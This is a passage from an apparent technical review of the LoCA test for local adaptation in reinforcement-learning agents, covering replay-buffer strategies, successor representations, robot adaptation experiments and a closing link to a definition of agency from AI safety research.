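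Discarding experience can hurt performance when the change is small. With gravity at 1.5 times normal, the agent that kept all its experience returned to about 900, roughly its level before the change, while the one that discarded experience levelled off at about 716.

### When old experience is worth keeping

Yang and colleagues studied this trade-off in more detail, again mainly with DreamerV3 on Walker. Everest Yang wrote the changepoint paper too, so the two studies are not independent. One agent trained on its full buffer and another only on its newest 10,000 transitions. A third used a buffer modelled on WMAR, a method that preserves a varied selection of past experience. The researchers averaged returns over the 90,000 frames after the change, in five runs:

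| Change | Full buffer | Newest 10,000 | WMAR-style buffer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Motor strength halved | 177 | 323 | 387 |
| One motor disabled | 232 | 404 | 418 |
| Motor strength halved and restored every 20,000 frames | 481 | 290 | 484 |
| No change | 936 | 735 | 816 |

Using only recent experience helped after a lasting change but hurt when the old dynamics kept returning. The WMAR-style buffer matched or beat the full buffer in all three cases where the dynamics changed, but the agent scored 120 points lower with it when nothing changed.

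Like Continual-Dreamer and ARROW, WMAR selects old experience so that an agent can still perform earlier tasks. LoCA doesn't require the agent to do this.

The size of the change also mattered. In a separate set of runs, using only recent experience lowered the return by 154 when motors lost 40% of their strength but raised it by 68 when they lost 50%.

Yang and colleagues explain the effect of size with the estimation model described earlier, in which outdated samples add ρ²M² to the expected squared error. Discarding old samples reduces the error when

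(ρ² − ρ_w²)M² > σ²(1/w − 1/N)

where M is the size of the change, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and N and w are the numbers of samples in the full buffer and in the recent window. The outdated shares of the two are ρ and ρ_w. The right side is the cost of having fewer samples.

This formula captures only part of the value of old experience. The simulated Walker has no random noise in its dynamics, yet training on recent experience alone lowered the score by about 200 points when nothing changed. The older data probably helped because it covered more positions and movements. The researchers acknowledge that their formula leaves out neural networks and changes in the agent's behaviour.

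They also tested whether the benefit came just from having a smaller buffer. After motor strength halved, a random selection of 10,000 transitions from the agent's whole history gave a return of only 128, compared with 288 for the newest 10,000 and 220 for the full buffer. Clearing the buffer once, at the change, and then letting it grow gave the best result in that comparison, 425. Keeping only recent experience also hurts performance before the change, whereas clearing the buffer once does not.

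Prediction error was a poor guide to which samples were out of date. One agent gave less weight to transitions that its current model predicted badly, and did about as well as the agent with the full buffer. Just after a change, the model predicts the new transitions badly, so this rule may have reduced the weight of the samples the agent needed.

In tests with a different simulated body, Cheetah, and with TD-MPC2, discarding experience again hurt performance when the old dynamics returned. It helped less consistently after a lasting change, adding 184 points on Cheetah but 8 points, with a standard error of 15, for TD-MPC2 with a disabled motor. TD-MPC2 still scored nearly 800 with its full buffer, so it had less to regain.

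### Why age is a poor guide to a local change

Yang and colleagues measure how well age identifies outdated transitions by calculating the probability that a randomly chosen outdated transition is older than a randomly chosen valid one. This probability is 1 after a single lasting change to the whole body. When the dynamics alternated, it fell as low as 0.53, close to chance, and in that case using only recent experience lowered the return by 287. At 0.87, there was little difference between keeping older experience and discarding it.

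This measure could mislead an agent after a local change. In the LoCA version of MiniGrid, the buffer can hold 300,000 transitions from Phase 1 and 1.5 million from Phase 2. The outdated rewards at T1 are older than everything from Phase 2 and, on average, as old as the rest of Phase 1. If they make up a small share of the buffer, the probability at the end of Phase 2 is about

(1.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) / 1.8 ≈ 0.92.

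The measure is high enough to suggest discarding old experience, but doing so would delete every record of T2. By then, most of the valid transitions come from the T1-zone. Because the measure only counts transitions, it doesn't reflect that the other valid ones are the agent's only information about the rest of the grid.

The study also introduces a rule that uses the robot's own movements to decide whether to discard old experience, without being given the motor strength. The rule estimates how strongly the joints respond to commands, locates any changes, and discards old experience only if the change is large and age is a good way to tell old experience from new. It made the better choice in 19 of 24 recorded runs, though always keeping old experience could have been right in as many as 19 runs too. Discarding was better in all five runs with motor strength permanently halved, but the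 rule chose it in only three of them. The rule also needs the complete recording, so a robot could not yet use it while operating.

### Robots that resume learning

*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* applies change detection and retraining to DreamerV3 on three robots, including a real one. The agent predicts observations and rewards up to 15 steps ahead and compares them with what happens. If either prediction error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, the agent resumes training, using only experience from after the change.

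| Robot | Change | Steps until behaviour stabilized |
|---|---|---:|
| Walker, simulated | One random joint's gear ratio halved | Under 10,000 |
| ANYmal, a simulated four-legged robot | Speed limit of one hind leg's motors cut to a third | About 5,000 |
| Model car, one-tenth scale | Move from simulation to a real track | About 10,000 |
| Same car | Socks on the rear wheels to reduce grip | About 10,000 |

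When learning began on the real car, it drove jerkily and crashed. It kept gaining speed and took tighter corners, and after about 40,000 steps (about 33 minutes at 20 steps per second) it earned roughly as much reward as it had in simulation. When the researchers put socks on its rear wheels, its reward fell by about 20% and it learned to drive a little more slowly.

The researchers conclude that larger changes take proportionally longer to adapt to, since the move to the real track took 40,000 steps and the socks took 10,000. This is weak evidence, because they did not measure the size of either change and the 40,000 steps include a long period of improvement after the driving was stable. Adaptation also wasn't certain, as one ANYmal run never settled and the system eventually ended the attempt.

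The socks come closest to a local change, because grip matters mainly in corners. But the car drove through those corners on every lap, so it could learn about each one directly. That is also why it could do without any of its earlier experience.

### LoCA2 and its slippery zone

LoCA2, which Alver and colleagues introduced alongside partial models, keeps the agent inside the T1-zone. In Phase 2, the zone becomes slippery, with a slip probability of 0.2. The rewards are the same as in LoCA1.

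The slipping hardly affects where an agent outside the zone should go. Alver and colleagues don't define a slip. If a slip wastes the move, each successful move takes 1/0.8 = 1.25 attempts on average, so crossing a zone ten moves deep takes 12.5 steps instead of 10. On Mountain Car, the best destination after the reward cut is T2 unless T1 is at least 69 steps closer, so an extra 2.5 steps changes the best destination only for the few states near that limit. On MiniGrid, where the zone is 2 by 2 cells, slipping would add about one step.

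On Reacher, slipping might also push the arm off its target. If this reduced the reward collected at T1 by a fifth, the arm would still earn about 3,200 per episode there with the original reward of 4, compared with 2,000 at T2. Slipping alone would therefore not make T2 the better target. With the new reward of 1, T2 is better even without slipping.

The version of partial models with separate reward heads, one of the agents that passed, stops updating its next-state predictions after a change, so it could not learn that the zone had become slippery. It still adapted on LoCA2 much as it had on the original test. This is further evidence that LoCA2 tests whether an agent can adapt to a new reward despite some disturbance to its movements, rather than whether it can apply what it learns about changed dynamics to unvisited states.

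### Testing a local change in dynamics

A stronger version would keep T1's reward at 4 and make T1 harder to reach. Slipping could do this, but with a discount factor of 0.99 and a zone ten moves deep, the slip probability would need to exceed about 0.88 before T2 became the better choice for an agent equally far from both end points.

Blocking T1 would be simpler. In Phase 2, the agent would start inside the T1-zone and find that the last move to T1 no longer worked. Evaluation would then test whether it went to T2 from outside the zone. Episodes in the zone would need a time limit because the agent could no longer reach an end point.

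Outdated experience could cause more trouble in this test than in the original one. Suppose the buffer holds k old records in which the last move reached T1 and m new ones in which it failed. A model that represents chance would predict success with probability q = k/(k + m). An agent next to T1 could expect to keep trying until it succeeded, so its predicted return would be

4q / (1 − γ(1 − q)).

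With γ = 0.99 and equal numbers of old and new records, this value is 3.96, almost the full reward of 4. It falls below T2's reward of 2 only when there are more than 100 new records for each old one. After a cut in reward from 4 to 1, the agent needs just over two new records for each old one. The agent could collect failed attempts at a blocked road quickly, since it might make one on nearly every step, but if its model treats the road as unreliable instead of blocked, it would keep going back for a long time.

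The experimenter could also reverse the change by blocking T1 in Phase 1 and opening it in Phase 2. Training would start inside the zone, so the agent wouldn't have to discover the opening from far away, as Dyna-Q had to in the shortcut maze. The test would show whether an agent that had found the opening from inside the zone would go there from everywhere else. None of the studies above ran either version.

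## What passing or failing the test shows

A LoCA result describes whether, after a local change, an agent acts near-optimally in places it hasn't revisited. Researchers also use the result to draw conclusions about the agent's internal workings. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues write that success is "impossible to achieve without an internal world model". That is too strong if a world model means a learned predictor of next states and rewards, because some agents without one could probably pass. Failing the test also doesn't show that an agent doesn't plan. PlaNet failed on Reacher although it compared 100,000 simulated action sequences for every plan.

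### Passing by replaying old experience

An ordinary Q-learning agent can repeat its updates on records from a replay buffer. Each record holds a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state. The agent never learns to predict any of these, so it is model-free in the usual sense.

If this agent has a LoFo buffer, new records in Phase 2 replace those of the old rewards at T1, while the records from the rest of the environment stay. Each replayed record moves the value of its action towards the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the recorded next state. Replaying old records therefore spreads the lower values out of the T1-zone, and records of moves towards T2 give the agent a better route. On a small grid without random events, where the agent has tried every action in every cell, these updates are the same as those of a Dyna-Q agent with a perfect model.

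A Dyna agent can generate experience for its extra updates from a learned model or replay stored transitions. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (Russek, Momennejad and colleagues, 2017) describes both options. None of the LoCA experiments described above included Q-learning with a LoFo buffer, so its success is only a prediction.

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* sets a higher standard for a world model than such a buffer meets, though one could argue that the buffer qualifies because looking up a record tells the agent what an action led to. Stored transitions can supply the data for a model, but they don't show that the agent can predict anything beyond those exact records. MiniGrid doesn't require such predictions, because an agent could record all 768 combinations of its 256 states and three actions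 in Phase 1. Passing there shows that the agent kept information about individual moves and combined it into new routes, but not that it could predict the result of a move it had never made.

### The successor representation

An agent can also store predictions without storing a model of single steps. A successor representation is a table M(s, s′) of how often the agent expects to visit each state s′ after starting in s, with later visits discounted. The value of a state is then

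V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) w(s′)

where w(s′) is the reward the agent expects in s′. When a reward changes, the agent corrects one entry of w, and the values of all the states that lead there change at once. *Predictive representations* (2024) describes this as storing the answers to certain queries, which makes them cheap to look up but leaves other queries without accurate answers.

The LoCA test requires one of those other answers. Take a corridor with 19 cells, T2 at the left end and T1 at the right, so the middle cell is 10 moves from each. Let γ be 0.97 and ignore the one-way boundary. In task A, the best action in every cell is to go right. Suppose that by the end of Phase 1 the agent moves right 95% of the time and left 5% of the time because of random exploration. From the middle, its chance of reaching T2 before T1 is then about one in 6 trillion. Its table gives these values:

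| Cell | Discounted arrivals at T1 | Discounted arrivals at T2 | Value in task A | Value in task B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One move left of the middle | 0.71 | Almost 0 | 2.85 | 0.71 |
| Middle | 0.74 | Almost 0 | 2.94 | 0.74 |
| One move right of the middle | 0.76 | Almost 0 | 3.04 | 0.76 |

Once the agent learns that T1 now gives a reward of 1, it lowers its value for the middle cell from 2.94 to 0.74 without visiting that cell again, which Sarsa(λ) can't do. But it still values the cell on the right more than the cell on the left, so it keeps going to T1, although going straight to T2 would be worth 1.52. It would turn left only in the two cells nearest T2, where its random moves sometimes took it to T2. Averaged over the corridor, it would get about 59% of the optimal return in task B, compared with 50% for an agent that hadn't changed at all.

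The outcome is different if the agent fills its table while moving at random, because the table then predicts that it will reach both ends equally often from the middle. In task A, the cell on the right is worth 0.57 and the one on the left 0.49, so the agent goes to T1. In task B, they are worth 0.24 and 0.29, so it goes to T2. It still makes mistakes near the ends. In task A, for example, it chooses T2 from the eight cells nearest T2, because a random walker starting there seldom reaches T1.

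This agent would earn about 89% of the optimal return in both tasks. It would count as adaptive with a cut-off of 80%, but would get no verdict with a cut-off of 90%, because its performance in Phase 1 would be too low. Random training is a plausible condition, since adaptive linear Dyna did best with entirely random training actions at two of its three noise levels. When an agent passes, researchers should therefore check how it explored before concluding that it plans with a model of single steps.

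Whether a successor representation counts as a world model depends partly on the definition. Russek and colleagues call it a sort of long-run transition model and say that learning it from experience is arguably not really model-free. However, a successor representation predicts future states for only one policy.

### Reward, transition and policy revaluation

Russek and colleagues separated three kinds of change in simulated mazes, two of them based on Edward Tolman's experiments with rats:

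- In reward revaluation, the agent explored at random. The researchers then placed it repeatedly at the location of a new reward, so that it received the reward without travelling there from anywhere else. The researchers tested whether it would take the shortest path there from the start.
- In transition revaluation, the agent learned a path to a reward, then found a barrier on it. As in LoCA, it experienced the change only locally, because the researchers repeatedly placed it beside the barrier.
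- In policy revaluation, the agent learned to go to one reward from two starting places, then discovered a larger reward elsewhere. It had to choose a route that its earlier behaviour had avoided.

They ran several algorithms on all three:

| Algorithm | Reward | Transition | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free values with one step of look-ahead | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Successor representation learned from visits | Passes | Fails | Fails |
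| Successor representation recomputed from single-step transitions | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Successor representation updated by enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Dyna-Q with enough replay | Passes | Passes | Passes |

The recomputed version fails the policy test because it combines up-to-date transitions with the agent's old action choices. The version with replay succeeds because each update assumes the best action under the new rewards. In the policy test, it made 10,000 such updates after learning about the larger reward. With too little replay, it could pass only the reward test, and Dyna-Q passed none of the tests.

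The LoCA setup changes a reward, but it has more in common with policy revaluation than with reward revaluation, because the agent has to correct the value of its old route and also work out the value of a route it had stopped taking. This makes LoCA stricter than the devaluation experiments on rats, which an agent with a successor representation can pass. A rat that stops pressing a lever for devalued pellets may therefore be using stored predictions about where its actions lead, without planning step by step.

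There is evidence that people use a successor representation, which stores predictions of future states. *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) found that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed sequences of events, as an agent with a successor representation would. But other algorithms could produce a similar pattern. One alternative, simulated in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, is a model-based learner that updates its rewards faster than its transitions, with learning rates of 0.9 and 0.3. Identifying an algorithm from behaviour is therefore difficult in people too, even with three kinds of change to compare, whereas LoCA uses only one.

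### Agents that have practised adapting

Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used a model-free algorithm to train a recurrent network on many related tasks. A recurrent network carries information between steps in its internal activity, so it can adapt to a new task without changing its weights. On a version of the two-step task, the trained network showed the pattern of choices expected of a model-based learner, although it had no separate, built-in model or planner.

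A network like this might pass a LoCA test if it had trained on thousands of LoCA environments, some with a reward of 4 at T1 and others with a reward of 1. But it might pass by using a shortcut. If it had learned a route to each end point, it would need to store only the last reward it received at T1 and go to T2 whenever that reward was below 2. It would then score perfectly in both phases without working out the consequences of the change. An experimenter could rule out this shortcut by testing the network on unfamiliar layouts or on a kind of change missing from its training, such as a blocked route.

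The standard setup gives the agent no practice at adapting to changes, since it experiences only one environment and one change. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* suggests including changes in the training phase and giving the agent its world model's error as an input. An agent trained this way could adapt faster, but its score would reflect its practice as well as its ability to plan.

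Freezing the agent during evaluation also becomes harder to define, because the recurrent network keeps what it has learned about the current task in its activity. Clearing that activity before an evaluation episode would erase what the network learned in Phase 2, while carrying it over from one evaluation to the next would let the agent learn from the evaluations. A fair test would save the activity at the end of Phase 2 and start every evaluation episode from that copy. For the method by Palafox and Fridovich-Keil, the experimenter would have to freeze both the base model and the corrections that the method generates.

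### What a failure can and cannot show

*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* lists four possible reasons for any incorrect action: the agent may be unable to recall what it needs, predict what will happen, compare the possible outcomes or put together a plan. It adds that a behavioural test can't show how an agent represents its predictions. Researchers have to inspect or alter the agent's parts to find that out. Experiments on the LoCA agents did this by mapping the predicted rewards and replacing the buffer, so they show more about why the agents failed than the agents' scores do.

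In the published NeurIPS reviews of the 2020 paper by van Seijen and colleagues, one reviewer saw little justification for making adaptation to a local change the measure of model-based behaviour, apart from its use in biology, and gave two counterexamples.

The first was a model-based agent that adapts slowly because it changes its predictions in small steps, as it might need to in a very random environment. How much this matters depends on the length of Phase 2. An agent that moves its prediction 0.1% of the way towards each new reward needs about 1,100 visits to lower its prediction for T1 from 4 to 2. If each visit takes 10 steps, that is 11,000 steps, well within the 50,000 steps of Phase 2 on the grid. With updates ten times smaller, it would need 110,000 steps and would fail even with a perfect planner.

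The second counterexample was the Brute, a model-free program that memorizes sequences of actions and the returns they earned. The reviewer expected such an agent to adapt very quickly. It might in Phase 3, which would give it a low LoCA regret. But in Phase 2 it would memorize only sequences that begin inside the T1-zone. Its stored returns for other starting places would still include the old reward of 4, so it should fail under the 2022 rules. The objection is therefore stronger against LoCA regret than against the 2022 test.

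Another reviewer pointed out that people look only a limited number of steps ahead and that psychologists have proposed various shortcuts to explain how they plan. In the corridor, someone who looked five moves ahead and relied on habit beyond that would go the wrong way from the middle. Most psychologists would still say that this person was planning, so LoCA's ideal is much more demanding than the everyday sense of "planning".

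A fourth reviewer doubted that a regret of 0 is always worth having, because the planning it requires could make an agent too slow to use. PlaNet already predicted 5 million steps for each plan on Reacher. The reviewer also wanted to see how the score could help improve an agent. In the later work on LoFo, for example, researchers used the test to find a specific fault and then to show that their repair worked.

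Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues answer part of this criticism by limiting their claims for the test. They present it as an analytical tool designed to examine one capability in isolation, and say that it is not a complete test of how well a method works. They also acknowledge that other forms of adaptivity matter. But they still call the tested capability a key feature of model-based behaviour, and the counterexamples are relevant to that claim whether or not the test is a benchmark.

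### How far the results generalize

The most complex environment the deep agents faced was a simulated arm with two joints. One of the NeurIPS reviewers didn't know how to generalize results from such simple problems to harder ones. A pass probably generalizes less well than a failure. LoFo needs samples from every neighbourhood, and partial models need clusters that match the rewards, and both requirements are easier to meet in a small environment. An agent that can't keep track of two rewarding places is unlikely to do better with hundreds, although it might if the larger environment gave it more varied experience.

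The number of runs also limits what a failure shows. Wan and colleagues ran each deep agent five times on Reacher. An agent that adapts in 45% of runs would still fail all five about one time in 20. With the 10 runs used in 2023, an agent that adapts in 26% of runs would have the same chance of failing them all. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against reliable adaptation than against occasional adaptation.

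Passing LoCA doesn't show that an agent would gather the experience it needs to adapt, because Phase 1 makes exploration easy. The agent starts from places throughout the environment, so it needs to explore little on its own to find both end points. The delivery robot doesn't have this help. If it had never driven on the south road before the tree fell, it couldn't work out how long that route was, even with perfect planning.

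In other respects, LoCA is harder than adapting in ordinary life. The robot would leave the fallen tree and collect new experience elsewhere the same day. LoCA's one-way boundary prevents this for up to millions of steps, so the network has an unusually long time to forget T2. An agent that fails for this reason might adapt well in a town where it kept moving around. But this doesn't explain why PlaNet and DreamerV2 failed when they kept their old buffers, because they still performed poorly in Phase 3, when they could access the whole environment again.

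The setup also has no equivalent of the control rats in the devaluation experiments. A control agent would spend just as long in the T1-zone during Phase 2, but the reward at T1 would stay at 4. If this agent also began going to T2, something other than the new reward must have changed its behaviour, such as errors in its predictions for states it no longer visits. A pass would be more convincing if the control agent kept going to T1.

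The yes-or-no verdict has some theoretical support. Russek and colleagues argue that model-based and model-free algorithms differ categorically on their tasks, because only a model-based agent can choose correctly in distant states before it has any new experience there. But measured returns vary by degree, and the corridor agent's 89% is neither a clear pass nor a clear failure. Researchers should therefore state their cut-off before running the test and report the returns along with the verdict.

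*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, published in October 2026, calls LoCA a "narrow local reward-change test". It says agents should revise a world model throughout a continuous life, and recommends testing whether they can predict the effects of actions under a different policy, combine relations they learned separately, and correct one relation without losing the others. LoCA tests only the last of these abilities, for a single reward. Even so, the paper firmly concludes from the LoCA results that learning a model and using it for search doesn't by itself enable an agent to selectively revise what it knows.

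### Claims about goal-directed systems

This conclusion also matters for an idea in AI safety research. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions came to have different effects. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. Kenton and colleagues want a reliable way to identify agents because an AI that competently pursues a goal could be dangerous in situations its designers didn't anticipate.

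Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, so it goes the way it chose only 75% of the time and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. By choosing right, the mouse finds it with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

If the ice changed so that the mouse went the way it chose only 25% of the time, choosing right would succeed 30% of the time and choosing left 70%. A mouse that adapted by choosing left would do much better than one that kept choosing right out of habit.

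The definition identifies agents but doesn't say that a particular design will adapt well. An argument that model-based systems have an advantage in a changing world needs three further premises:

- The effects or rewards of actions change often enough to matter.
- A system that adjusts to these changes achieves its goal better than one that doesn't, even after paying for the extra computation.
- A learned model and a planner enable the system to adjust from the limited experience it gets.

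In the LoCA experiments, a learned model and a planner were not enough for unmodified PlaNet and DreamerV2 to adapt to local changes. The successful repairs show that the same basic designs can adapt in small environments if the agent also discards the right experience. The evidence therefore counts against assuming that a system will adapt just because it contains a model and a planner. The experiments don't show how often relevant changes happen outside the laboratory, and they make adaptation worthwhile by design, since T2 gives twice as much reward as T1 in task B.

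Failing LoCA doesn't disqualify a system as an agent under Kenton and colleagues' definition either. Their test assumes the system is aware of the change. The mouse could learn about the new ice over many trials, and the researchers would measure its behaviour once it had finished learning. DreamerV2 with a cleared buffer learned task B once it could train throughout the environment, so its training process adapts in this sense. Even Sarsa(λ) would qualify, because it also learns task B when it can visit every state. LoCA is stricter because it tests agents without that experience.

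Kenton and colleagues also distinguish a training process from the policy it produces. They compare a trained policy to a thermostat, which would not adapt if the heater began to cool the room, although its designers would have built it differently had they known this would happen. Most trained policies are not agents on this account, because they stay fixed after training. PlaNet is less clear. With its weights frozen, it can still search for a new plan if someone corrects its reward model, but it can't make the correction itself. A recurrent network like the one Wang and colleagues trained could adapt to some changes with its weights frozen, so the case for calling the network itself an agent is stronger, even though it has no separate planner.
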